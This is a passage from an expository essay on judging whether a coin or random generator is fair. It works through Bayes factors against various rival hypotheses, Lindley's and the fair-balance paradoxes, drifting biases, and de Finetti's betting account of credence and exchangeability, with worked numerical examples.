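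Positions 1, 4 and 9 are perfect squares, so suppose the relabelling continues at 16, 25 and so on. A coin that gives a million hails in a row has landed heads on the 1,000 square-numbered tosses and tails on all the others. Describing this sequence in heads and tails takes slightly more words, but the description is still very short. Speakers of either vocabulary would therefore reject the idea that the coin is fair, even though they can disagree when there are only nine tosses.

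A relabelling that follows no rule still needs the correction for many tests. There are 512 ways to choose which of nine tosses to relabel, and for any string at least one choice turns it into hhhhhtttt. Specifying that choice takes nine bits, as many as the string itself, so anyone who chooses the relabelling after seeing the tosses has simply encoded the string in it. If someone fixed an arbitrary list of a million positions beforehand and the coin then gave a million hails, that would be strong evidence against fairness, because the list would have been a successful prediction.

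But the theorem does not specify which language to use, and for short strings the constant can determine which ones count as simple. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to modify a language so that a very short program prints a long string of the designer's choice. *LT^2C^2* (2013) likewise notes that every sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. According to *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013), the problem is worst for strings shorter than the description of the universal machine, which is typically hundreds or thousands of bits long. Stoppard's 85 heads are well below that length. So the 20 bits allowed earlier for "all heads" were an assumption about the language.

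Gurevich and Passmore illustrate the problem with 41 tosses that all land heads except the last. The phrase "all tosses but the last one came up heads" has 41 characters, counting spaces, so it is no shorter than writing out the tosses. They propose building a small language for each case, containing only the relations that matter to it. If the wife of a lottery's president wins, the language should include "close relative of the president", which need not be short in a universal computer's language. It should include little else, because a large vocabulary gives too many events short descriptions. Ideally, the person who builds the language does not know the outcome. This advice is sensible but relies on judgement, and Shen knows of no serious attempt to fix a standard language for statistical tests.

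Vitányi argues that if the shortest program for an n-bit string has k bits, the string is about 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ times more likely to have come from a simple cause than from fair tosses. He presents this as an objective form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. But his calculation models a "cause" as a computer running a program whose bits come from coin tosses, and real faults in coins and circuits need not arise that way. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) critically examines the claim that this approach provides a foundation for Occam's razor, which he lists among its "purported gains".

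Fitelson and Osherson explain the suspicion differently. They point out that, before any tossing, it is fairly plausible that a person might control the coin, because there are so many people about, and that such a person might well produce a long run of heads. Laplace reasoned in much the same way about letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". That arrangement is as possible as any other, but because the word is in use, it is far more probable that somebody arranged the letters than that they fell that way. On this view, 85 heads are suspicious because two-headed coins and skilled tossers exist, whereas nobody has come across a device that favours hails.

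## How far can data move a reasonable credence in fairness?

Eighty-five heads in a row look suspicious partly because two-headed coins exist. Every Bayes factor compares fairness with a specific alternative like this, so the buyer cannot work out how far a printout should lower a credence in fairness without saying what else the box might be. "Not fair" is too vague an alternative, because it doesn't assign a definite probability to any printout.

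### A coin of unknown bias

The usual rival to fairness is a coin with independent tosses and a fixed but unknown chance of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally credible. Under this "uniform rival", every count of heads from 0 to n in n tosses has the same probability, 1/(n + 1).

To see why, draw n + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the coin's chance of heads, and each of the others decides one toss, which is heads if that number is smaller than the first. If the first number is 0.7, for example, each toss has a 0.7 chance of heads. The count of heads is how many of the other numbers are smaller than the first, so it depends only on where the first number ranks among all n + 1. Since every rank is equally likely, every count from 0 to n is too.

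Ten zeros in ten tosses therefore have probability 1/11 under the uniform rival and 1/1,024 under fairness. The Bayes factor is 1,024/11, or about 93 to 1 against fairness, and a buyer who began with a 90% credence in fairness should lower it to about 9%. Five zeros and five ones have probability 0.246 under fairness and again 1/11 under the rival. This result favours fairness by 2.7 to 1 and raises a 90% credence to 96%.

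This gives another answer to the puzzle about equally likely strings. Under fairness, all 1,024 strings of ten bits have the same probability. Under the uniform rival, each possible number of ones has probability 1/11. Only one string has no ones, so the string of ten zeros has probability 1/11, while each of the 252 strings with five ones has probability 1/2,772.

### A thousand tosses

Suppose a coin gives 561 heads in 1,000 tosses. A fair coin gives exactly this count with probability 0.0000146. Under the uniform rival, which makes every count from 0 to 1,000 equally likely, the probability is 1/1,001, so the data favour the rival by about 68 to 1. A 90% credence in fairness means odds of 9 to 1. This evidence changes the odds to 9 to 68, which lowers the credence to about 12%.

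Exactly 500 heads would be the strongest evidence for fairness that the count could provide. The probability of that result is 0.0252 if the coin is fair and 1/1,001 under the alternative, which favours fairness by only about 25 to 1. The 90% credence would rise to 99.6%, and a sceptic who began at 10% would reach 74%.

Datta, Polson and colleagues (2026), in *A New Look at Bayesian Testing*, derive an approximation that covers both cases. For a coin and the uniform rival, the Bayes factor in favour of fairness is about √(2n/π) × e^(−t²/2), where t is the distance of the count from n/2 in standard deviations. With 1,000 tosses, the square root is 25.2 and a standard deviation is 15.8 heads. For 500 heads, t is 0 and the Bayes factor is 25.2. For 561 heads, t is 3.86 and the exponential is about 1/1,700, which reduces the Bayes factor to about 1/68.

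The p-value for 561 heads is about 0.00013, which seems much worse for the coin than 68 to 1. With 532 heads, the two methods give conflicting results. The p-value is 0.046, so a tester using the 5% standard rejects fairness, but the Bayes factor is 3.3 to 1 in favour of fairness. This conflict, which statisticians call Lindley's paradox, arises because the p-value does not depend on how well any rival hypothesis predicted the result. A fair coin gives exactly 532 heads about once in 300 trials, but the uniform rival does so only once in 1,001.

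The gap widens with more data. Datta and colleagues show that the break-even value of t² grows like the logarithm of n. At 1,000 tosses, getting about 540 heads leaves the buyer's credence unchanged, and the p-value is about 0.01. At a million tosses, the break-even p-value is about 0.00026.

### Other rivals, other answers

In 2002 the *Guardian* reported that a Belgian one-euro coin, spun on its edge 250 times, had come up heads 140 times. A statistician told the paper that this looked very suspicious, since an unbiased coin would give so extreme a result less than 7% of the time. Green Tea Press' *Think Bayes*, following the physicist David MacKay, compares fairness with four versions of "biased". The data favour a coin with a chance of heads of exactly 140/250 over a fair one by 6.1 to 1, but that chance was taken from the result itself. They favour a coin biased 60:40 in an unknown direction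 by 1.3 to 1. The factor is 0.47 if all possible chances of heads are treated as equally likely, and 0.84 if values near one half get more weight, so the data favour fairness over both of these versions. The figure of 6.1 is still useful as a limit, because no alternative with independent tosses and a fixed bias can do better against fairness on these spins.

The choice matters even more with 1,000 tosses. The table starts from a 90% credence in fairness. Its last rival, which Bartoš and colleagues used for their tosses, is a coin whose chance of heads has a 95% probability of being between 49% and 51%.

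| Rival | 561 heads: odds against fairness | New credence | 500 heads: odds for fairness | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or 40%, equally likely | 38 to 1 | 19% | 730 million to 1 | almost 100% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 68 to 1 | 12% | 25 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Very close to 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 83% | 1.05 to 1 | 90.4% |

An even split overwhelmingly favours fairness over a 60:40 bias but barely favours it over a tiny one. Bartoš and colleagues' almost perfectly even record of heads and tails therefore favoured fairness by only six to one over the narrow rival. The same tosses would have favoured it by about 470 to 1 over the uniform rival. In Datta and colleagues' formula, the factor for fairness is inversely proportional to the density of the rival's credence around one half, which is about 80 times as high for the narrow rival as for the uniform one.

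The narrow rival is more sensible for an ordinary minted coin. Bartoš and colleagues cite a remark that everyone talks about biased coins but nobody has seen one, and physics supports this unless somebody bends the coin or lets it spin on the ground. A box from an unknown seller has no such record, so a wide rival suits it better.

Even so, the 83% in the table should worry the buyer. Fairness and the narrow rival both gave 561 heads a probability of less than 1 in 30,000, and the Bayes factor shows only which of these two poor predictions was slightly better. A coin with a 56% chance of heads would have made the result about 1,700 times more probable than a fair coin would. *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) likewise warns that a Bayes factor can strongly favour the null hypothesis even when rivals left out of the comparison predict the data much better. For example,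 5,100 heads in 10,000 tosses favour fairness over the uniform rival by about 11 to 1, but they also favour a 51% coin over a fair one by about 7 to 1.

*On Bayes factor functions* (2025) recommends reporting the Bayes factor for a range of alternative hypotheses, each centred on a different plausible effect size. A simple version for the 561 heads would compare the fair coin with one fixed bias at a time. The tosses favour a 51% coin over a fair one by 9 to 1, a 56% coin by 1,700 to 1 and a 60% coin by 75 to 1, but they favour the fair coin over a 65% coin by 12,000 to 1. Readers can then apply the beliefs they already have about coins, but there is no longer a single number to quote.

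### Why support for fairness builds up slowly

The next table compares fairness with the uniform rival when the share of heads is exactly 50% and when it is exactly 60%.

| Tosses | 50% heads | 60% heads |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.5 to 1 for fairness | 2.5 to 1 for fairness |
| 100 | 8 to 1 for fairness | 1.1 to 1 for fairness |
| 1,000 | 25 to 1 for fairness | 22 million to 1 against |
| 10,000 | 80 to 1 for fairness | more than 10⁸⁵ to 1 against |

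In the middle column, the evidence grows with the square root of n, so a hundred times as many tosses makes it only ten times as strong. These figures are the best case because they assume an exactly even split, which a fair coin rarely produces. After 1,000 tosses, a fair coin gives a factor below about 20 to 1 half of the time.

The square root arises because the uniform rival includes biased coins that are nearly fair. A count of 500 heads in 1,000 tosses rules out most of the rival's range, since a coin with a 30% or 70% chance of heads could hardly have produced it. The biases that remain plausible amount to a band about four percentage points wide around one half, which is 1/25 of the full range and gives the 25 to 1. With 100 times as many tosses, the band is a tenth as wide, but it never disappears, because the rival always includes coins too close to fair for the data to distinguish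 from a fair one.

Evidence against fairness grows exponentially, like compound interest. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, each toss multiplies the odds in favour of "60%" over "50%" by about 1.02 on average, so they double roughly every 34 tosses. A rival hypothesis that spreads its credence evenly over all possible biases incurs a penalty for doing so, but the penalty grows only as √n, so the exponential growth soon outweighs it. *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023) credits the general result to the statistician Philip Dawid and remarks that researchers have rather neglected it.

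The first two rows of the right-hand column look odd. If the coin really has a 60% chance of heads, the data match that chance exactly but still favour fairness, and at first more data make the mistake worse. Three heads in five tosses favour fairness by 1.9 to 1, and 18 in 30 by 2.5 to 1. The psychologist Huisman argued in 2022 that this disqualifies Bayes factors as a measure of evidence. In *This behavior strikes us as ideal*, Sarafoglou, Bartoš and colleagues (2023) reply that it follows from probability theory and that the statistician Harold Jeffreys had explained it in 1939. They compare it to looking for an animal in a dim room. Someone who sees no elephant or sheep has some reason to think the room is empty, and more reason after seeing no mouse either. A closer look then reveals a beetle, which would not have been a surprise to someone who had expected one from the start.

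Their reply is mathematically convincing, but it means that a factor of 8 or 10 in favour of fairness over a vague rival hypothesis may show the buyer only that any bias is not large.

The slow growth can also be avoided if the rival hypothesis excludes probabilities close to one half. Against the 60:40 coin, support for fairness grows exponentially too, so 500 heads in 1,000 tosses favoured fairness by 730 million to 1. A buyer who cares only about biases of ten percentage points or more can therefore quickly get strong evidence that the coin has no such bias. This is a weaker conclusion than the seller's claim that the coin is fair.

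### Credences that cannot move

A credence of exactly 1 in fairness corresponds to infinite odds, and multiplying those by a Bayes factor leaves them infinite.

In Entropic Thoughts' *The Hypothesis of the Fair Coin*, Alice tosses a coin 50 times and gets 50 heads. Someone who has assumed that the coin is fair must still give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. Bob's coin gives the 561 heads in 1,000 tosses used above, and he invites bets on the share of heads in the next four billion tosses. A bettor who assumes that this coin is fair must name a range as narrow as 49.9975% to 50.0025%. A bettor who started with the uniform rival would name a range of about 53.5% to 58.7%.

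The essay concludes that data which make sense under an assumption can never discredit it. That is true only if the credence in the assumption is exactly 1. Suppose a person is 99.9999% sure that Alice's coin is fair and leaves one chance in a million for the uniform rival. Fifty heads in a row favour the rival by 2⁵⁰/51, or about 22 trillion to 1, so the credence in fairness falls to about 1 in 22 million.

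The right amount of initial doubt depends on the set-up. Entropic Thoughts quotes an example from the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, in which the tosser changes the coin each time, or replaces some tosses with dice, number plates and telephone numbers. Fifteen "heads" in a row would then give much less reason to expect a sixteenth than if they came from a single coin, since it is hard to think of a fault that all these things would share.

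Bayesians often defend their method with a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Doob proved in 1953. Roughly, as data accumulate, a person's credence in a hypothesis will, with probability 1, converge to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. But that probability is the person's own, so it gives no weight to anything they have ruled out. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, point out that anyone who gives a hypothesis a credence of 1 will stay certain of it even if it is false, and that this certainty feels the same to them as justified certainty.

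People can be certain of things without noticing. In one of their examples, a person regards the order of the tosses as irrelevant, and is therefore certain that the share of heads will settle to some limit. This person would be wrong about a box that printed one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, because its share of ones swings between about a third and two thirds forever. Yet they would never doubt that the share will settle, however much of the printout they saw.

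The comparison between fairness and the uniform rival also misses dependence between tosses, because both hypotheses assume the tosses are independent. The alternating box from the first section prints 500 ones in every 1,000 bits, so the comparison favours fairness by a factor of 25 to 1 after 1,000 bits and 800 to 1 after a million. The buyer therefore becomes steadily more confident that the box is fair, which is false. If the buyer had initially given "the box alternates" a probability of one in a million, alternation would be more than 500 times as credible as fairness after 30 bits.

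The opposite mistake is to give fairness a credence of exactly 0. A buyer might reasonably think that no physical coin is perfect, and so ask only which way the coin is biased. Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, supposes that the buyer gives credence 1/2 to "biased towards heads" and 1/2 to "biased towards tails", with all biases in each direction equally credible, but that the coin is fair. Ideally, the buyer would stay near 50:50, since both hypotheses are false and neither is closer to the truth.

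If the coin is fair, the credence in "biased towards heads" never settles, and in the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It depends almost entirely on t, the number of standard deviations by which the proportion of heads exceeds one half, and t keeps fluctuating by about the same amount however long the tossing goes on. After 1,000 tosses with 516 heads, the credence in a heads bias is about 84%. With 521 heads it passes 90%. A fair coin leaves the buyer more than 90% sure of one false bias or the other about a fifth of the time, whether it is tossed a thousand times or a million. Autzen takes the result from Yang's *Fair-balance paradox, star-tree paradox, and Bayesian phylogenetics* (2007). Yang's worry is that biologists' software reports spuriously high confidence in particular evolutionary trees.

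Excluding coins that are nearly fair makes the problem worse. Suppose the coin is fair, but the buyer believes that its chance of heads is either 60% or 40%. Each head multiplies the odds on "60%" by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 516 heads and 484 tails, the odds are 1.5³², or about 430,000 to 1. In the limit the buyer becomes certain of one of the two false hypotheses, and each is equally likely to be the one. Autzen proves that the same happens when the buyer spreads credence evenly over all biases beyond some minimum size in each direction. The result is less alarming when one false hypothesis is closer to the truth than the other, because the credence then goes to the closer one.

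Autzen calls the paradox an unattractive feature of Bayesian inference. In its first version the harm is limited, because the buyer's estimate of the chance of heads still converges to one half. After 516 heads, the buyer who is 84% sure of a heads bias would price a bet on the next toss at 51.6%, only slightly above the fair 50%. The buyer with only two options would price it at 60% and lose money steadily. Someone who wants to know which way a coin leans should look at the estimated size of the lean before the confidence in its direction.

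### A bias that drifts

Every rival so far, except the alternating box, has had a fixed bias. Bialek (2005), in *Should you believe that this coin is fair?*, considers an observer who suspects that the bias changes over time. The tosses are independent given the bias at each moment, but the bias drifts between heads and tails, averaging zero. The observer knows roughly how long a bias in one direction lasts but not how strong these biases are, so he or she spreads credence over all strengths, including very weak ones.

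A wandering bias barely changes the total count of heads, because leans in opposite directions cancel. It makes tosses close together agree slightly more often than they should, which is much harder to detect. A fixed bias becomes detectable once it exceeds roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of tosses, but a wandering bias has to reach about N^(−1/4). For 10,000 tosses, these thresholds are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. Far more weak-bias hypotheses therefore remain consistent with the data, and support for fairness grows only as N^(1/4), so making it ten times as strong takes 10,000 times as many tosses.

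Bialek then asks how often a truly fair sequence will leave this observer thinking that drift is more likely than fairness. Apart from a slowly changing logarithmic term, the probability of this error falls as N^(−1/4). His example assumes that

- only 10% of the sequences the observer meets are truly random,
- the typical bias, where there is one, is strong enough to change the chance of heads from 50% to about 88% or 12%,
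- each lean lasts for about ten tosses.

After 10,000 tosses, the error probability is still about 25%. Bialek concludes that nobody could toss a coin long enough to arrive with high confidence at the idea of a fair coin.

The 25% comes from a formula for very long sequences. Working out his integral numerically for 10,000 tosses gives a figure nearer 18%, which doesn't change the point.

The starting credence of 10% has a large effect. An observer who began with even odds would make the error only about 1% of the time after the same 10,000 tosses. Bialek's formula implies that multiplying the initial odds against fairness by nine multiplies the number of tosses needed for the same error rate by 9⁴, or 6,561. In a test against one known, fixed bias, a few extra tosses would offset the longer odds. If a coin is known to land heads either 50% or 60% of the time, even an observer who starts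 with a 10% credence in fairness has less than a 1 in 10²² chance of misjudging a fair sequence of 10,000 tosses.

The result also depends on an assumption about the observer's credence in extremely weak drift. Bialek notes that the exponent of N depends on how this credence behaves as the strength of the drift approaches zero. If the credence falls to zero in proportion to the strength, the error shrinks as N^(−1/2) instead. If the observer rules out all drift below some minimum strength, the error falls exponentially again. So his conclusion applies to an observer who doubts fairness from the start and takes seriously biases too weak to matter for most purposes. A buyer of cryptographic keys might well be such an observer, but someone tossing a coin to decide who washes the dishes has no reason to be.

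Drifting biases do occur in practice. Bartoš and colleagues found that their tossers' coins landed on the side they started on about 51.5% of the time at first, but that this bias almost vanished with practice, after some 10,000 tosses. Because of how they tossed, the tendency to repeat the previous result drifted too, and Bialek shows that the same analysis applies to such drifts. When Bartoš and colleagues allowed for differences between tossers, the Bayes factor for an overall same-side bias fell from about 10¹⁷ to 2,359, which is still enough to raise a 50% credence in the bias to 99.96%.

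## What can betting odds say about a hypothesis that is never settled?

The buyer in the previous section stated a 90% credence in fairness, but we did not explain what that number measures. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently proposed that a person's credence in an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet on it. For example, if a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and someone would either buy or sell it for 75 cents, their credence in rain is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1 in favor.

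### Credence as a price

Ramsey thought this less artificial than it sounds, because people bet whenever they act on an uncertain belief. Someone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run. De Finetti had his students name prices for Italian football results and invited the porter to join in. The porter, who knew the most about football, nearly always did best.

Gillies tells that story in *The subjective theory*, a textbook chapter that also sets out the rules for the bets. A bettor names a price before the bookmaker decides whether to buy or sell tickets, and how many. A bettor who knew that the bookmaker wanted to sell would name a low price, or a high one if the bookmaker wanted to buy. A bettor who doesn't know has a reason to name the price that seems right.

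Nothing so far makes these prices behave like probabilities. The usual argument that they should is that otherwise a bookmaker can make the bettor lose money whatever happens. Suppose a bettor prices a ticket on heads at 60 cents and a ticket on tails at 50 cents. The bookmaker sells the bettor one of each for $1.10, pays $1 on whichever wins and keeps 10 cents. If the two prices add up to less than $1, the bookmaker buys both tickets from the bettor instead.

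The argument for the rule for multiplying probabilities uses three tickets. Suppose the bettor prices a ticket on a head in the first toss at 50 cents. The bettor also asks 50 cents for a ticket on a head in the second toss, which the seller refunds if the first toss is a tail. A ticket on two heads should then cost 25 cents, but the bettor prices it at 30. The bookmaker sells the bettor the two-heads ticket, buys the refundable ticket, and buys half a ticket on the first head for 25 cents. The table gives the bookmaker's gains in cents.

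| Result | Two-heads ticket | Refundable ticket | Half ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | −70 | +50 | +25 | +5 |
| Head, then tail | +30 | −50 | +25 | +5 |
| Tail first | +30 | 0 | −25 | +5 |

De Finetti called prices *coherent* if no combination of bets guarantees a loss. By the Ramsey–De Finetti theorem, prices are coherent if and only if they obey the rules of probability. One half of the proof shows how to build a trap like this one whenever prices break the rules. The other half shows that when prices obey the rules, the bookmaker's average gain, weighted by the bettor's own probabilities, is zero, so the bookmaker cannot gain in every case.

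Coherence is a weak requirement, since someone who prices a $1 bet on heads at 90 cents for every toss of an ordinary coin still meets it. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that de Finetti never thought coherence was enough. He expected people to reason carefully from everything they knew, and warned them against picking a number carelessly because it was "subjective" anyway.

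### A ticket that nobody can cash

Now suppose the ticket pays $1 if the seller's box is fair. No finite printout can prove or refute fairness, so the bet will never be settled. If the bettor has to pay in advance, the ticket is worthless even to someone certain that the box is fair. If money changes hands only when the bet is settled, the bettor can agree to any price without losing anything, even 90 cents for a ticket on "fair" and another 90 cents for one on "not fair".

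Berkovitz argues that bets on unverifiable events are never settled, so the threat of a sure loss cannot distinguish coherent prices from incoherent ones. De Finetti accepted this limit and assigned probabilities only to verifiable events. He interpreted verifiability loosely, calling the notion "often vague and illusive" and allowing highly idealised kinds of checking.

The two parties could agree to settle the bet with a statistical test. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if 10,000 bits contain between 4,900 and 5,100 ones. Someone sure that the box is fair should value the ticket at about 96 cents, since a fair source misses that range about 4% of the time. Someone sure that the box alternates between 0 and 1, and so is not fair, should bid more, because they would value the ticket at a full dollar. The price a bettor would pay therefore measures their credence in the test result, and an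 observer can infer their credence in fairness only by also knowing which alternatives they have in mind.

### Laws of nature have half the problem

Philosophers of science had already met this difficulty with universal laws. Someone who bets that all swans are white loses if a black one turns up but can never win, because there may always be another swan. Gillies accepts betting as a reasonable measure of belief in many cases, but not for universal laws and theories.

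Betting odds can still give some information about a law, because a bet *against* it can pay. Suppose the law is that all swans are white, and a ticket pays $1 if anyone finds a non-white swan. A person who is 90% sure of the law should not pay more than 10 cents for the ticket, and may pay less if an exception could exist without anyone finding it. Someone who pays 10 cents must therefore be at least 10% unsure of the law. A bet against a generator's fairness doesn't provide even this minimum, because no printout would prove the generator unfair.

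A second reason why a bet on a law may be worth nothing is that the law may have probability zero. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes the mathematician Laplace's rule: if all n cases so far have a certain feature, the next will have it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 white swans, the next is white with probability 99.9%. But the probability that the next 1,000 are all white is only about 50%, for the next million it is 0.1%, and for all future swans it is zero. Laplace's rule starts by treating every possible proportion of white swans as equally likely, which gives any single proportion, including 100%, probability zero. Treating every possible bias of a generator as equally likely likewise gives "exactly 50%" probability zero, so the buyer in the previous section had to set aside a separate 90% for fairness at the start.

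The philosopher Rudolf Carnap concluded that nobody needs to bet on a law. In his example, an engineer relies on the laws of mechanics for one bridge and perhaps a few others, and doesn't need to bet on every object in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* attributes to Carnap, and in another version to John Stuart Mill, the view that induction runs primarily from observed cases to the next case, with the general law as a middle step that people can leave out. Imre Lakatos complained in 1968 that this produced a theory of confirmation with no theories in it.

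Lakatos had a point about physics, where people want to know whether a theory is true. Carnap's approach better suits someone buying a random generator, because the buyer will use only a finite number of bits, and bets on those bits do get settled.

### Bets on the next few bits

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the next ten tosses are all heads. Someone certain that the coin is fair should value it at 1/1,024 of a dollar, or about 0.1 cents. Someone else is 90% sure that the coin is fair and puts the other 10% on the previous section's uniform rival, which gives ten heads a probability of 1/11. That person should value the ticket at 0.9/1,024 + 0.1/11 of a dollar, or about 1 cent. The 10% doubt about fairness raises the ticket's value about tenfold, and almost all of that value comes from the rival hypothesis.

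An observer can infer the bettor's credence from the price only if they know that the rival hypothesis is uniform. Suppose the bettor is still 90% sure of fairness but thinks that an unfair coin would land heads either 60% or 40% of the time. The ticket is then worth only 0.12 cents. A bettor with the uniform rival who was about 99.8% sure of fairness would quote the same price.

A second ticket, which pays $1 million on *twenty* heads in a row, can distinguish these two people. The person with the 60:40 rival should offer about $2.70 for it, and the person with the uniform rival about $110. The prices differ because twenty heads are very unlikely even with a 60% coin, whereas the uniform rival includes coins that land heads nearly every time. De Finetti's best-known theorem is about how much such prices can reveal about a person's beliefs if the person quotes one for every possible sequence.

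### Exchangeability

The theorem applies to people for whom the order of the results doesn't matter, so they give the same price to all sequences with the same numbers of heads and tails, such as HHT, HTH and THH. De Finetti called events priced this way *exchangeable*. Exchangeability is a condition on a person's prices and doesn't refer to an unknown chance inside the coin.

Exchangeable tosses need not be independent. The bettor with 90% on fairness and 10% on the uniform rival prices HH and TT at 25.8 cents each, and HT and TH at 24.2 cents each. A single head costs 50 cents, so all four pairs would cost 25 cents if the tosses were independent. After one head, this bettor's price for another rises to 51.7 cents, while someone certain of fairness would keep it at 50.

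De Finetti's theorem, which Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, traces to de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, covers a person who would regard the tosses as exchangeable however long they went on. The person's prices are then exactly those of someone who believes that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance p of heads, that the tosses are independent given p, and that p has a certain probability distribution. In symbols, the price of any particular sequence with h heads and t tails is the average of

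pʰ(1 − p)ᵗ

over that distribution. The full set of prices for finite sequences determines the distribution, so two people with different credences about the bias must disagree about the price of some finite ticket.

The condition about length matters. Suppose a box shuffles five 0s and five 1s and prints them. All 252 possible strings are equally likely, so the ten bits are exchangeable. But any nine bits determine the tenth, which is impossible with independent tosses of a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0 and 1. The theorem does not cover this box because the sequence can't continue beyond ten bits and stay exchangeable.

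To measure a bettor's credence that a coin is fair using bets that people can settle, we can offer the bettor tickets on longer and longer runs of tosses. Each ticket pays $1 if the share of heads falls within a band around one half, and the band is narrower for longer runs. The bands below are wide enough that a fair coin's share of heads almost always falls inside them.

| Tosses | Ticket pays for | Price at 90% fair, 10% uniform |
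|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 to 70 heads | 94 cents |
| 10,000 | 4,800 to 5,200 heads | 90.4 cents |
| 1,000,000 | 498,000 to 502,000 heads | 90.03 cents |

The prices settle at about 90 cents because the rival uniform hypothesis gives the band less and less probability. A bettor who instead put the 90% on a coin with a 50.1% chance of heads would quote almost the same first two prices and about 88 cents for the third. With 100 million tosses and a band of 49.98 to 50.02 million heads, that bettor's price would drop to almost nothing, while the first bettor's would stay at about 90 cents.

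So a credence in fairness can be the limit of prices on events that people can check, although none of those events is fairness itself. In practice, nobody can reach that limit. Whatever the longest run people can bet on, someone who puts 90% credence on a narrow enough band of biases around one half will quote nearly the same prices as someone who puts it on exactly one half.

De Finetti saw the theorem as a replacement for the usual assumption that tosses are "equally probable" and "independent". Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* quotes a preface in which he presents exchangeability as a bridge between his approach and the older one. Dawid warns against reading too much into the theorem. A person with exchangeable opinions is certain that the share of heads will settle, but the theorem doesn't show that the actual coin's share will, and no observation can test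 the assumption of exchangeability itself. A person who prices tickets on that assumption has already ruled out the alternating box.

### Opening the box

The other way to get a usable price is to find someone who knows the source and will reveal it. In the earlier example of a bag with three fair coins and one two-headed coin, a ticket on "fair" is worth 75 cents after the buyer draws a coin, and turning the coin over settles the bet. The organiser of a guessing contest can also settle bets by recording beforehand where each sequence came from.

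Disclosure also makes a sure loss possible again. Before the first toss, the buyer can price a ticket on "fair" that the bookmaker refunds if the toss gives tails. Given the 75-cent price and the chances of the two kinds of coin, the only coherent price is 60 cents. Bayes' rule gives the same figure for the credence in "fair" after one head, so the bookmaker can guarantee a loss for a buyer who plans to respond to the evidence in any other way.

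Turning a coin over shows that it has two different faces, not that it is fair. The people in Bartoš and colleagues' experiment tossed ordinary coins, which still landed on their starting side slightly more than half the time. The parties are really betting on which source from a list was in use, having agreed to call one of them fair. That may be good enough for a bag of coins, but an engineer who opens a physical generator can report which circuit is inside and may still not know whether it has a small bias.

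The prospect of disclosure can also distort the price. Suppose the buyer is 50% sure that the box is fair, and all tickets are refunded if the seller refuses to open it. The buyer expects a seller to open a fair box every time and a rigged one a quarter of the time. The box is therefore fair in 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%, of the bets that get settled, so the buyer should pay up to 80 cents for a ticket even though he is only 50% sure that the box is fair. To avoid this distortion, the parties need someone whose decision to disclose the answer doesn't depend on what it is.

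### When all the prices agree

If nobody opens the box, bets on its output cannot distinguish between certain beliefs about it. Suppose the buyer suspects that the box contains a tape of n prewritten bits, without knowing what any of them are.

There are 2ⁿ possible tapes, and the buyer has no reason to favour any of them, so each gets a credence of 2⁻ⁿ. The box prints whatever string is on its tape, so the buyer's credence that it will print a particular string is also 2⁻ⁿ, the same as the probability that a fair source would print it. Every ticket on the n bits pays $1 if the box prints a string in some set. Its value in dollars is the number of strings in that set divided by 2ⁿ, whether the buyer assumes that the output is fair or that it is predetermined in a way the buyer knows nothing about.

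This is easy to check with two bits. The possible tapes are 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with credence 1/4. The chance that the first bit is 1 is 0 for two tapes and 1 for the other two, so the average is 1/2. The chance of printing 11 is 1 for one tape and 0 for the other three, so the average is 1/4.

Watching the output doesn't help a buyer decide between fairness and the tape, because the Bayes factor is exactly 1 for every printout. A buyer who starts out 90% sure of fairness and gives 10% to the tape will still be 90% sure after a million bits. Someone certain of the tape will quote the same prices as that buyer throughout. After k bits, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the tapes are still possible and half of them continue with a 1, so a ticket on the next bit still costs 50 cents.

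This doesn't contradict de Finetti's theorem. The person who believes in the tape sets exchangeable prices, and the theorem correctly represents them as the prices of someone certain that the coin is fair, even though this person doesn't hold that belief. If a bettor thinks in terms of independent tosses, the theorem identifies their credence about the coin's bias, but an observer can't use it to determine whether a particular bettor thinks that way.

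De Finetti would not have objected to this. In another part of the preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* quotes, he wrote that probabilistic reasoning is the same whether people are uncertain about an unforeseeable future, an unnoticed past, or something they could compute but won't make the effort to. The last case fits a pseudorandom generator whose program and seed are available.

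The proof depends on the buyer knowing nothing about the tape, but real suspicions are usually more specific. If the buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the box just alternates, starting with either bit, a ticket on 0101010101 is worth about 0.6 cents instead of 0.1. The proof also covers only bets on a single run. If the buyer can restart the box and suspects that the tape will rewind, a ticket on the second run starting with the same twenty bits as the first is worth close to a dollar under the tape hypothesis and about a ten-thousandth of a cent under fairness.

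Equal prices also don't mean that the two boxes are equally safe to bet on. Suppose the buyer offers to buy or sell tickets on each bit at 50 cents, and the seller has a copy of the tape. The seller will take the winning side every time, and after 1,000 bits the buyer will have lost $500. With a fair box, the buyer would lose nothing on average by making the same offer.

### Why a price may misstate a credence

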